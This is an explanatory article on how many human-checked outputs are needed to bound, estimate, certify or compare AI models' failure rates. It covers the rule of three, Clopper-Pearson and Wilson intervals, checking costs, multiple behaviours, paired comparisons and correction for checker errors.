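# How many human-checked examples it takes to be confident about an AI model's behaviour

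## What does checking a sample of a model's outputs tell you?

AI models produce more text, code and decisions than any group of people could read. A developer, a regulator or a hospital thinking of buying a model must therefore have qualified people check a sample of its outputs, and infer from that how often the model goes wrong overall. Factories have long inspected batches of parts this way, and pollsters use the same arithmetic to measure opinion. How much one can conclude from a sample depends on its size and, at least as much, on how it was chosen.

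Suppose an assistant answers a million questions a day, and its developer can pay experts to check 3,000 of the answers. One large real check was about that size. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2025) reported that journalists from 22 public broadcasters had evaluated more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and found at least one significant issue in 45% of them. Many checks are far smaller. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, audited 100 randomly selected cases in the early days of an AI tool that advises its clinicians.

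### The basic terms

A *failure* is an output that shows the unwanted behaviour, as defined before checking starts. For the assistant, a failure is an answer with a factual error that could mislead the person who asked. The *checker* is the person who examines each answer and marks whether it is a failure, and a marked answer is a *checked example*.

The definition of failure can change the measured failure rate a good deal. In Utah, Doctronic runs an AI that renews prescriptions, and physicians review its decisions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and in 97% of all cases at least one physician found the renewal appropriate. The failure rate is therefore 9% if one physician's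 doubt counts as a failure, and 3% if both physicians must have doubts.

The *failure rate*, written p, is the share of outputs that are failures. At a failure rate of 0.5%, the assistant gives 5,000 misleading answers a day. The rate also depends on what counts as an output. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from the model card for Claude 2, an early model from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 test prompts, about 1.2%, had led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal. But the model had answered each prompt five times, giving 1,640 responses, and Anthropic did not publish how many of those were harmful. Nobody outside the company can therefore work out the failure rate per response, which is the rate users experience.

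A failure rate is always relative to a *target distribution*, the mix of inputs and situations that the rate describes. For the assistant, this could be all the questions users ask on an ordinary day, in the proportions they ask them. It could also be only the medical questions, which would probably have a different failure rate.

A *random sample* is chosen by chance, with every answer having a known probability of selection. In the simplest version, that probability is the same for every answer, as when a program draws 3,000 of the day's million answers by lottery.

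Suppose the experts find 15 failures among the 3,000. The best estimate of the failure rate is 0.5%, but another sample of the same size might have contained 10 failures, or 21. The *upper bound* is the highest failure rate still compatible with the checked examples at the chosen confidence level, and here it is about 0.77%. The *confidence level* describes the procedure that produced the bound. If the team repeated the exercise many times with new samples, at least 95% of its bounds would lie above the true rate. Saying that this particular bound has a 95% probability of lying above the true rate is a different claim, and it needs further assumptions. If the experts had found no failures, the upper bound would still be about 0.1%, which would allow up to 1,000 misleading answers a day.

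The precision of a random sample depends on how many answers people check, and hardly at all on what fraction of the total that is. Checking 3,000 answers would give practically the same bound whether the assistant answered one million questions a day or ten million.

### Four purposes

In *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, Husain and Shankar (2026) give developers a different number for each stage of the work: about 100 records of user sessions to discover how an application fails, then 100 to 200 expert labels per type of failure to set up and validate an AI judge (a model that scores outputs in place of a person). These numbers are sensible for building a product, but they are too small to show that a failure rate is below 1%. Even if 200 randomly drawn answers contain no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is still about 1.5%.

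It helps to separate four things that people want from checking.

Sometimes testers only want to know whether a failure exists. One confirmed example is enough to show that it does, however it was found. Random sampling is a poor way to search for one. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a random sample of 100 answers has only about a 10% chance of containing a failure. A tester who suspects that the assistant muddles drug doses can instead ask it about drug doses directly.

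Estimating the rate takes more checks. If the rate is near 1%, the experts need to check about 1,500 randomly chosen outputs to estimate it to within half a percentage point either way.

Certifying a model means showing that its failure rate is below a limit set in advance. For a limit of 1%, Kaur's figure is 299 checks with no failures. If the true rate were 1% or more, that result would occur less than 5% of the time. But a model with a true failure rate of 0.5%, well within the limit, would pass only about 22% of the time. Certifying a model while allowing a few failures takes a larger sample.

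Comparing two models requires the most checks of the four. Suppose a developer says that a new version has halved the failure rate, from 1% to 0.5%. In 299 checks of each, the old version would fail about three times on average and the new one once or twice, so chance could easily reverse the order. Kaur calculates that it takes about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting such a halving, with a 5% risk of seeing an improvement where there is none. A sample large enough to certify a model can therefore be much too small to show whether it is better than its predecessor.

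### Why the sample has to be random

Random selection gives failures and sound answers the same chance of being chosen. On average, the share of failures in the sample therefore equals the share among all the answers, and probability theory describes how far any one sample is likely to differ from that. This is the entire basis for drawing conclusions about a million answers from a sample of 3,000, and it doesn't apply when a person picks the examples.

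*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives the example of an image classifier for cats and dogs. Among 1,000 random photos of these animals in Germany, about 571 show cats and 429 show dogs. The classifier recognises about 543 of the cats and 365 of the dogs, for an accuracy of 90.7%. A tester who photographed only cats would report 95%, and one who photographed only dogs would report 85%. Both would have measured correctly, but neither figure is the accuracy a customer in Germany would experience.

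With a language model the gap can be much wider, since nobody can list all the kinds of question in advance. Kaur describes the extreme case in general terms, noting that almost all failures may occur on inputs that the test rarely includes but users send constantly. A test with no failures then places no upper bound on the failure rate in use, unless there is other reason to think that the test inputs and users' inputs have similar distributions.

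A dispute over Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above its search results, concerned whether the test questions resembled real searches. The start-up Oumi ran 4,326 searches using SimpleQA, a public set of factual questions, and found 91% of the answers accurate in February, as TechSpot reported. The New York Times' *How Accurate Are Google's A.I. Overviews?* combined a result of roughly nine in ten with Google's more than five trillion searches a year to estimate tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, so the estimate holds only if every search produces an AI Overview and people search for the sort of thing SimpleQA asks. Google objected that the study "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google", in a statement quoted in The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026).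 Google has an obvious interest in saying so, but it is right. The error rate on real searches could be lower or higher than 9%, and we can't tell which from SimpleQA questions alone.

Test suites can also overstate how often a model fails. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on conversations built around cases that earlier models had handled badly, and warns that "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic." Such a suite is reasonable for checking whether a new model does better on known trouble spots, but it wasn't meant to measure the failure rate in ordinary use.

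The US standards agency NIST draws a related distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. It separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider set of similar questions, and asks evaluators to state which they mean. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain. Questions similar to those in a benchmark may still be quite unlike the ones users ask.

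Checking more examples does not make up for choosing them badly. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, tested this on PRISM, a collection of conversations in which users had rated every response, so the true average was known. They drew samples in which responses that users had rejected came up at about twice the rate of the others, then analysed them as if the draw had been random. The error did not shrink as the sample grew. The 95% intervals narrowed around the wrong value, so they contained the true average far less than 95% of the time. A developer who reviews only the answers that users complain about has the same problem. *ASSERT* (2026), which describes a system for auditing AI models with generated test conversations, likewise acknowledges that more conversations make the estimate more precise only for the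 audit as designed, and that a claim about real traffic needs a separate argument connecting the audit to that traffic.

Random sampling from live use is feasible. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes how Pinterest uses a daily random sample to measure what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. The system gives risky and widely seen content a higher chance of selection, then corrects for this with weights. The chances can be unequal as long as they are known and none is zero.

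### What the checks cost

The bill for checking is a product:

total cost = number of checks × expert time per check × price of that time

Suppose, for illustration, that an expert takes ten minutes to check each answer and charges $100 an hour. The checks for the four purposes would then cost roughly the following.

| Purpose | Checks | Expert hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for kinds of failure | 100 | 17 | $1,700 |
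| Estimate a rate near 1% to within half a point | 1,500 | 250 | $25,000 |
| Certify a rate below 1%, with no failures found | 299 | 50 | $5,000 |
| Detect a halving from 1% to 0.5% between two models | 7,358 | 1,226 | $123,000 |

The cost of checking depends as much on the time per check as on the number of checks. If each output were a long piece of software or a legal analysis that took an expert five hours to check, the 299 checks would cost about $150,000. The formula also leaves out the cost of producing the outputs. This doesn't matter for an assistant already in use, since those conversations exist anyway, but Kawano and colleagues note that running a single model through one large benchmark suite could cost $9,337 in computing fees before anyone had graded an open-ended answer.

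A pilot in Utah shows how quickly the price of expert time limits checking. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nolla Health's AI writes first prescriptions for acne, for patients who pay from $4.99 a month. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact for the next 400, and then reviews a weekly sample. At $100 an hour, a $4.99 monthly fee buys about three minutes of a physician's time, so reviewing every case would be hard to sustain. If the physicians found no errors in the first 500 patients' prescriptions, the upper bound on the error rate would still be about 0.6%, even assuming, generously, that all later patients resemble these.

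The next sections cover how many checks a claim needs, whether AI judges or better sampling can reduce that number, and how the time and price of a check change as the work gets harder.

### Four assumptions behind the simplest bounds

The bounds quoted so far hold under conditions that real evaluations often meet only in part.

- The sample is random, and each check brings separate information. Test prompts written from a common template tend to succeed or fail together. In one of Kaur's examples, with 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between their results, the prompts carry only 29% of the information that their number suggests. On those terms 3,000 checks would be worth fewer than 900.
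- The checker is always right. Oumi used an AI model to grade Google's answers, and Google replied that the grader could err and that some of the reference answers in SimpleQA were themselves wrong. Human experts make mistakes too.
- The model does not change. Oumi had measured 85% accuracy in October, when Google's answers came from an older version of its Gemini model, against the 91% of February. Each figure applies to one version.
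- Later uses are like those tested. On its alignment blog, OpenAI compared its models' behaviour on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, with their behaviour in current use. WildChat predicted the real rates of undesirable behaviour to within about a factor of three on average, so a rate of 0.1% measured on the old conversations could easily be 0.3% in use.

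## How many checked examples does it take to bound a failure rate?

Suppose experts check n answers chosen at random from those an assistant gave in a day, and find them all sound. The failure rate is probably low, but it could still be above zero. A short calculation shows how high it could plausibly be, and most of the sample sizes in this field follow from it.

### When the sample contains no failures

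If the failure rate is p, a randomly drawn answer is sound with probability 1 − p, and n separately drawn answers are all sound with probability (1 − p)^n. At a failure rate of 2%, 300 checks would all come back clean only about 0.2% of the time, so a clean sample practically rules that rate out. A much lower rate, such as 0.5%, would often produce one. The upper bound is the rate at which a clean sample has a probability of exactly 5%:

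(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost the same as −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≤ about 3/n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. It gives the upper bound of about 0.1% quoted earlier for 3,000 clean checks. The exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), gives slightly lower values in small samples, such as 9.5% instead of 10% for 30 checks.

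The rule has a long history in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons when many were reporting no deaths, or even no complications, in their series of keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can only say that the death rate is below about 3%.

AI developers are in the same position. In *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), language models translated plain English into a formal language that engineers use to describe systems, and revised any attempt that failed an automatic check. All 604 cases eventually passed. The researchers concluded only that the failure rate was below about 0.5% for the mix of prompts and the four models they had tested.

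Kaur applied the bound to public safety test suites. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model responds safely to all of them, the upper bound on its rate of harmful responses is 0.57%, or one in 174. That is good evidence against a rate of 1%. But a model with a true rate of 0.1% would produce no harmful responses on AdvBench 59% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.01% would do so 95% of the time.

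Solving the equation for n gives the number of clean checks needed for a given limit. The costs are again based on a rate of $100 an hour, with each check taking either ten minutes or five hours.

| Limit on the failure rate | Clean checks needed | Cost at 10 minutes each | Cost at 5 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | $1,000 | $30,000 |
| 1% | 299 | $5,000 | $150,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $50,000 | $1.5 million |
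| 0.01% | 29,956 | $500,000 | $15 million |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | $5 million | $150 million |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | $50 million | $1.5 billion |

A limit ten times lower takes ten times as many checks. For a limit of one in a million, checks that take ten minutes each add up to about 500,000 hours, or about 280 years of full-time work for one person. Some safety-critical software has to meet far lower limits. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that a limit of one in a billion would take three billion runs without a failure, so claims at that level rest on more than sampling.

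Five hours of expert time is a reasonable assumption. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) cites a set of 510 contracts that law students labelled and experienced attorneys reviewed, at an estimated cost of $2 million, or about $3,900 per contract. Labelling a whole contract takes more work than marking one output as sound or not, but at that price 299 checks would cost about $1.2 million.

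Raising the confidence level takes far fewer extra checks than lowering the limit. The 3 in the rule of three is roughly the natural logarithm of 20, because 95% confidence leaves a one-in-20 risk of a false bound. The figure rises to 4.6 for 99% confidence and 6.9 for 99.9%. A 1% limit takes 299 clean checks at 95% confidence and 459 at 99%. Going from 95% to 99.9% cuts the risk of a false bound by a factor of 50 but takes only 2.3 times as many checks.

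### When failures turn up

A sample of a few hundred outputs will often contain a failure or two. In 1934, Clopper and Pearson published the standard method for bounding the failure rate in this case. If the checkers found k failures in n checks, the upper bound is the failure rate at which the probability of finding k or fewer is exactly 5%. With k = 0, this is the same equation as before.

When failures are rare, the upper bound is about 4.7/n after one failure, 6.3/n after two and 17/n after ten. The bound moves closer to the observed rate as failures accumulate. For example, at an observed rate of 1%, the upper bound is about 1.7% with 10 failures in 1,000 checks and about 1.2% with 100 failures in 10,000.

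*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) shows that a test of the minimum size cannot allow even one failure. The researchers wanted to certify that their system reads long records of events without error at least 99% of the time. Each test input held about 43,700 events and passed only if the system read all of them correctly. With 299 passes and no failures, the lower bound on reliability is 99.003%. A single failure would reduce it to 98.4%, and a test that allows one failure needs 473 inputs. The 299 inputs contained about 13 million events, but the researchers counted them as 299 checks because errors within one input may be related.

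Each additional failure raises the number of test runs needed to support the same limit. To show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5%, *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates AI systems trained by trial and error, requires 45 test runs with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two or 132 with three.

A test that allows more failures requires more checked examples, but it is much less likely to reject a model whose true failure rate is well below the limit. The table below shows this for a limit of 1%. All five plans have a 5% risk of passing a model whose true failure rate is 1%.

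| Failures allowed | Checks needed | Cost at 10 minutes each | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.5% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | $5,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | $7,900 | 32% | 92% |
| 3 | 773 | $12,900 | 46% | 99% |
| 5 | 1,049 | $17,500 | 57% | over 99% |
| 12 | 1,941 | $32,400 | 82% | over 99% |

The 299-check plan only makes sense for a developer who has reason to think the model's failure rate is far below the limit. If the true rate is 0.5%, the developer needs about six and a half times as many checks to have a good chance of passing.

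The team has to choose the plan before it sees the results. Suppose it plans 299 checks, finds one failure, and then does another 174 to reach the 473 that allow one failure. The model then has two chances to pass, and one with a true failure rate of 1% would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Valid methods for stopping early or continuing need a slightly stricter bound at each look.

### Estimating the rate

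A bound only shows that the failure rate is below some level. A hospital needs an estimate of the rate itself to predict how many corrections its staff will have to make each week.

The usual textbook tool is Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, which applies to any score between 0 and 1. Under it, the average of n random checks misses the true average by t or more with probability at most 2e^(−2nt²). By this bound, a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence takes 18,445 checks, about 60 times the 299 checks without a failure that show a rate to be below 1%.

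Much of that number comes from allowing for the worst case, a failure rate of 50%, where results vary most. A hundred flips of a fair coin can easily produce anything from 40 to 60 heads, but 100 answers from a model with a 1% failure rate will nearly always contain between zero and three failures. For a failure rate p, the variance of a single pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and about 0.01 at 1%. Hoeffding's inequality has to hold at every failure rate, so it doesn't use the lower variance of rare failures.

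Variance-aware bounds, of which Bernstein's inequality is the best known, take the variance into account. For a failure rate of 1% and the same margin of one percentage point, Bernstein's inequality reduces the number of checked examples needed from 18,445 to about 980. But nobody knows the variance beforehand, so in practice the team has to estimate it from the same checks, which raises the number needed.

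Choosing the wrong formula adds more unnecessary checks as the limit falls. Hoeffding's inequality requires about 15,000 checks with no failures to show that a rate is below 1%, and about 1.5 million to show that it is below 0.1%, because a limit 10 times lower requires 100 times as many checks. The exact calculation requires 299 and 2,995, respectively.

The exact calculation, known as the Clopper-Pearson bound, is also hard to improve on. *Certified by Abstention* (2026) compared it with a refined Hoeffding-type bound and a newer bound based on betting, using each to certify the error rate of tools that check AI models' step-by-step reasoning. Neither beat Clopper-Pearson in any of 21 settings. The theoretical reason is that, for a fixed number of pass-or-fail checks, the test behind Clopper-Pearson is the most powerful one that doesn't settle borderline cases by a coin toss. Hoeffding's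 inequality is still useful for graded scores, such as ratings from 0 to 10, where counting failures doesn't work.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cer-Eval*, studied the question for language models in general. They define *test sample complexity* as the smallest number of test questions with which any method can estimate a model's average score to within ε, with confidence 1 − δ. If all one knows is that scores lie between 0 and 1, this number grows in proportion to

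(ln(1/δ) + ln ln(1/ε)) / ε²

They proved that no method can improve on this for all models and tasks. Halving the margin of error therefore quadruples the number of checks, whatever the method. The small ln ln(1/ε) term accounts for the extra checks needed to monitor the results as they come in and stop once the estimate is precise enough.

To do better, one has to know more about the model or the task. The Cer-Eval method groups questions on which the model seems to score similarly, estimates the variance within each group, and draws the next question from the group that contributes most to the remaining uncertainty. Wang and colleagues tried it on OpenAI's GPT-4o with MMLU and MATH, two large sets of questions. It needed 30% to 40% fewer questions than the full set when they accepted a margin of error one and a half times as wide as the full set's, but only 5% to 10% fewer when they kept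 the full set's margin. In their simulations, the true value lay inside the interval in all 20 repetitions of each scenario, though 20 repetitions without a miss are, on their own, compatible with a miss rate of up to 14%.

Wang and colleagues also ran the method on more than 200 models using AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answer to a reference answer. Larger models seemed to need more test questions, because their win rates were closer to 50%, where the variance is highest. They draw the hopeful conclusion that evaluation will need fewer questions as models improve further.

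That holds for a fixed margin in percentage points, but a better model usually calls for a narrower margin. If the failure rate is around 0.1%, an estimate with a margin of one percentage point is useless. It makes more sense to set the margin as a share of the failure rate, and then the number of checked examples needed goes up as failures become rarer.

The number of failures in a random sample typically varies by about its own square root. If the checkers find k failures, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√k of the estimated rate. A 20% margin therefore requires k = (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 failures. Finding that many takes roughly 96/p checks, where p is the failure rate, so 9,600 checks at a rate of 1% and 96,000 at 0.1%. At ten minutes a check and $100 an hour, these would cost $160,000 and $1.6 million. Estimating a rate this precisely takes about 32 times as many checks as showing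 that it lies below the same level using a sample with no failures.

People who monitor farm animals face the same question. *How many to sample?*, a set of statistical guidelines for measuring animal welfare, gives the sample size needed for the 95% upper bound to lie, on average, a tenth above the true rate. Inspectors need to examine 5,711 animals if 5% have a welfare problem, and 29,799 if 1% do.

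### Error bars on small samples

Most published error bars come from a different formula, which assumes that the sample average follows the bell-shaped normal distribution. If the observed failure rate is r, the 95% interval is

r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n)

The central limit theorem, the "CLT" in the title of Bowyer and colleagues' paper, justifies the formula only for large samples. The formula breaks down when the checks find no failures, because r and the term under the root are then both zero and the interval has no width. Twenty checks without a failure would therefore seem to prove that the model never fails.

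Bowyer and colleagues used simulations to measure how often each kind of interval contains the true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1 and, for each one, simulated 200 test results at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. The 95% intervals from the normal formula contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer.

The 2.5-point shortfall is an average over all accuracies, most of which are nowhere near 0 or 1. The formula is much less reliable for rare failures. At a true failure rate of 1%, 100 checks contain no failures 37% of the time, and the interval then has zero width and excludes the true rate. Even with 3,000 checks, a true rate of 0.1% produces only about three failures on average, and the interval contains the true rate only about 80% of the time. The paper advises against using the normal formula below a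 few hundred data points. For rare failures, it is safer to go by the number of failures instead, and to distrust the formula when there are only a handful.

The normal formula can also lead to a wrong decision. Suppose the checkers find one failure in 300 examples. The formula gives a 95% upper bound of 0.9%, so the model seems to meet a limit of 1%, but the exact bound is 1.6%. A developer who relied on the normal formula with 300 checks would pass a model with a true failure rate of 1% about 20% of the time.

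The *bootstrap*, another popular method, has a similar weakness. It draws thousands of new samples from the checked examples and measures how much the results vary. But if the checked examples contain no failures, the new samples won't either. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) ran simulations with 15 to 100 examples and found bootstrap intervals overconfident almost everywhere.

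For pass-or-fail results, both Bowyer and colleagues and Arawjo recommend an interval that Wilson published in 1927. It corrects the normal-approximation formula for small samples, and standard software includes it. Bowyer and colleagues consider Clopper-Pearson too cautious because its intervals are, on average, wider than 95% confidence requires. They are right if the aim is an accurate error bar on a chart, but certification needs a guarantee that holds even when the true failure rate is exactly at the limit. A one-sided bound from Wilson's formula would certify a rate below 1% after 268 clean checks, yet a model with a true rate of 1% passes that test 6.8% of the time. Clopper-Pearson requires 31 more clean checks, which brings that risk below 5%.

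### Bounding several behaviours at once

Developers usually want to know about more than one kind of failure. The assistant might give false medical advice, reveal private data or invent a legal case, and an expert can check each answer for all of these.

Suppose there are 20 such behaviours and the team calculates a 95% bound for each. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being false, so on average up to one of the 20 will be false. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false bound could be up to 64%. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% equally among the bounds, allowing each a 0.25% chance of being false. The team can then be at least 95% confident that all 20 bounds are true, whether or not the behaviours are related, because the chance that at least one is false can't exceed the sum of the separate chances.

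This costs surprisingly little. For m behaviours, the number of clean checks becomes

n ≈ ln(m/0.05) / p

With a limit of 1% on the failure rate, one behaviour takes 299 checks and 20 behaviours take 597. The number doubles because dividing a 5% chance of error among 20 behaviours leaves 0.25% for each, which is the square of 5%, and squaring a number doubles its logarithm. A hundred behaviours take 757 checks, and a thousand take 986.

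These figures apply to behaviours that never appear in the sample. If one of the 20 appears once, bounding its rate below 1% takes about 820 checks. Each check also takes longer when the expert has more to look for. If every extra behaviour adds half a minute to a ten-minute check, a check for 20 behaviours takes nearly 20 minutes. With twice as many checks, the total checking time is almost four times as long.

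The team needs fewer examples if none of the 20 behaviours appears in the sample. It can then treat "any of the 20" as a single kind of failure, and 299 answers without one put the combined rate below 1% with 95% confidence. The same bound applies to each behaviour, because none can be more common than all 20 combined. A sample this clean is likely only if the combined rate is very low. If each behaviour occurred in 0.05% of answers and they never overlapped, the combined rate would be 1%, and 299 answers would have only a 5% chance of showing no failures.

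Dividing a 5% chance of error among several claims can matter a great deal when samples are small. *RubricWorld* (2026) describes a method for improving the scoring guides that AI judges use, and tests whether each change makes some judgements worse. In one example with four claims and a limit of 8%, each claim needs 53 clean cases if they share the 5% equally, compared with 36 if each uses the full 5%. If a claim has too few cases for even a perfect result to support it, the method marks it as unsupported. An evaluation team could apply the same rule before checking any examples.

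### Comparing two models

If a new version of a model halves the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, Kaur finds that AdvBench's 520 prompts have only a 23% chance of detecting the improvement. The largest of the eight suites in the study, with 2,100 prompts, has a 59% chance.

The usual formula for the number of checks per model shows why:

n ≈ 6.2 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 6.2 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. The top of the fraction adds together the random variation from both models. The bottom is the square of the gap between their failure rates, which must be small if both models are good. For failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, the formula gives the 3,679 checks per model mentioned earlier. If the team also wants to detect whether the new version is worse, Kaur's figure is 4,670.

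When the newer model halves the failure rate, the formula simplifies to about 37/p checks per model, where p is the older model's rate. Detecting a drop from 0.1% to 0.05% takes about 37,000 checks per model, which would cost over $1.2 million for the pair at ten minutes a check. Detecting a smaller relative drop, from 1% to 0.9%, would take about 116,000 checks per model, so human checking alone can't support most claims that a new version is slightly more reliable.

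Testing both models on the same questions can considerably reduce the number of answers to check. Some questions are hard for any model, and giving them to both removes much of the chance variation from the comparison. Only the questions that one model fails and the other passes show which is better. In the best case, the new version fixes half of the old one's failures and adds none of its own. Five questions on which the models differ would then be enough, because if the models were equally good, all five would favour the new version only one time in 32. If the old version fails 1% of the time, about 1,340 questions give an 80% chance of finding five. The experts would check about 2,700 answers in total instead of 7,358. If the two models fail on unrelated questions, using the same questions for both doesn't reduce the number.

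Researchers disagree about the best error bars for such paired comparisons. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method, which starts from an assumption about how the two models' results are likely to be related. Arawjo found that an older, simpler formula by Bonett and Price was much faster and more reliable in the worst cases, and that the Bayesian method gets worse beyond about 125 examples. Detecting a halving of a 1% failure rate takes over a thousand questions even in the best case, so the simpler formula looks like the better choice here.

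The number of comparisons grows quickly with more than two candidates. In Arawjo's example, a developer choosing among eight models and five prompts has 40 combinations and 780 possible pairs. Dividing the 5% equally among 780 comparisons would be too strict, because all the combinations are tested on the same questions and their results tend to be correlated. For samples of at least 30, Arawjo recommends corrections that account for this correlation, such as the Romano-Wolf procedure.

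## What if the people checking make mistakes?

The bounds in the last section assume that the checker judges every output correctly, but real checkers miss some failures and mark some sound outputs as failures. A checker's *sensitivity*, s, is the share of real failures it catches. Its *false-alarm rate*, f, is the share of sound outputs it marks as failures. When real failures are rare, false alarms can far outnumber them even if f is small.

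### Recovering the true rate

A checker marks an output as a failure either because it is one and the checker caught it, or because it is sound and the checker got it wrong. The observed failure rate, q, is therefore

q = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Suppose the assistant's true failure rate is 0.1%, and the experts have a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. Among 10,000 answers there are about 10 failures, and the experts catch 8 of them. They also wrongly mark about 100 of the 9,990 sound answers as failures. They report a failure rate of 1.08%, almost 11 times the true one, and only about 7% of the answers they mark are real failures.

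Solving the formula for p gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

This is the *Rogan-Gladen correction*, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the example, the correction gives (1.08% − 1%) / (80% − 1%), or 0.1%, which is correct.

The correction works fairly well when what is being counted is common. Indeed's *Calibrating LLM-Based Population Estimates with Human Validation* describes how the job site used an AI model to sort about 4,000 records, of which the model marked 56.4% as positive. Human reviewers checked about 100 records and estimated the model's sensitivity at 73.5% and its false-alarm rate at 22.2%. Correcting for these errors raised the estimated share of positives to 66.6%. The 95% interval ran from 48% to 85%, and nearly all of that width was due to measuring the model's errors on only about 100 records.

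The correction is close to useless for rare failures. In the assistant example, chance alone would move the number of alarms by about 20 either way, so the corrected rate could be anywhere from −0.16% to 0.36%. The team also has to know the false-alarm rate very precisely. If the true rate is 1% but the team believes it is 0.8%, the corrected estimate is 0.35% instead of 0.1%. If the team believes it is 1.2%, the estimate is negative. Measuring the false-alarm rate to within 0.05 percentage points, which is still half the failure rate, would take about 152,000 checks of answers already known to be sound.

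Sensitivity matters much less here than false alarms. Indeed's formula for the variance of the corrected rate multiplies the uncertainty about sensitivity by p², which is tiny, and the uncertainty about false alarms by (1 − p)², which is almost 1. Pinterest's paper *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* reports the same imbalance, with the relative error from false alarms growing as f/p.

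Both formulas also divide by s − f, which is small for a poor checker, so errors in the other inputs are magnified. Fiedler (2026) notes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the variance grows as 1/(s − f)², and that epidemiologists have found cases where the corrected estimate is further from the truth than the raw one.

When correcting for false alarms gives a negative estimate, teams usually replace it with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI classifier with a false-alarm rate of 3.2% to find similar comments in reviews of scientific papers, and set the corrected rate to zero whenever the observed rate was below 3.2%. Such a zero doesn't show that there is nothing to find. Replacing negative estimates with zero also biases the average upwards, because it raises only the lowest estimates. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence*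 (2021) found this bias in simulations with a prevalence of at most 5% and a false-alarm rate of at least 5%. With both at 1%, the 95% intervals contained the true rate in only 90% or 91% of runs.

Error rates measured on one model may not apply to another. In Fiedler's test with biology questions, one AI judge had an s − f of 0.38 on answers from one model and 0.09 on answers from the other. Applying the same correction to both models in that subject gave a confident result that favoured the wrong one. Human checkers could cause the same problem if one model's mistakes are harder to spot.

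### When the checkers find nothing

A clean sample is easier to interpret. Each output raises an alarm with probability at least p × s, so the rule of three applies to p × s instead of p:

p ≤ about 3/(s × n)

False alarms don't invalidate this bound, since they only make a clean sample less likely. The table is based on ten minutes per check at $100 an hour, as before.

| Sensitivity | Upper bound after 3,000 clean checks | Clean checks for a 1% limit | Cost |
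|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10% | 299 | $5,000 |
| 80% | 0.125% | 373 | $6,200 |
| 50% | 0.20% | 598 | $10,000 |
| One third | 0.30% | 898 | $15,000 |
| 20% | 0.50% | 1,497 | $25,000 |

A team can use a mediocre checker if it knows the checker's sensitivity, which is the share of real problems the checker catches. If nobody has measured the sensitivity, a sample with no reported problems puts no bound on the true problem rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that caught about a fifth of the problems in a deployed system for customer transactions, and argues that without independent human data, a team can't infer anything about the true rate from a reported rate of 0%.

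### How often experts miss errors

Most of the direct evidence comes from medicine and is discouraging. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed two thirds of the flawed drafts on average, and only one physician dealt with all four. Epocrates reports that they sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts unedited. Yet 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

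That is a sensitivity of about one third. The physicians were answering patients rather than auditing a model, and someone told to look for errors would probably catch more. But 22% of the drafts were flawed, and a checker who sees only one failure in a thousand outputs may well be less alert.

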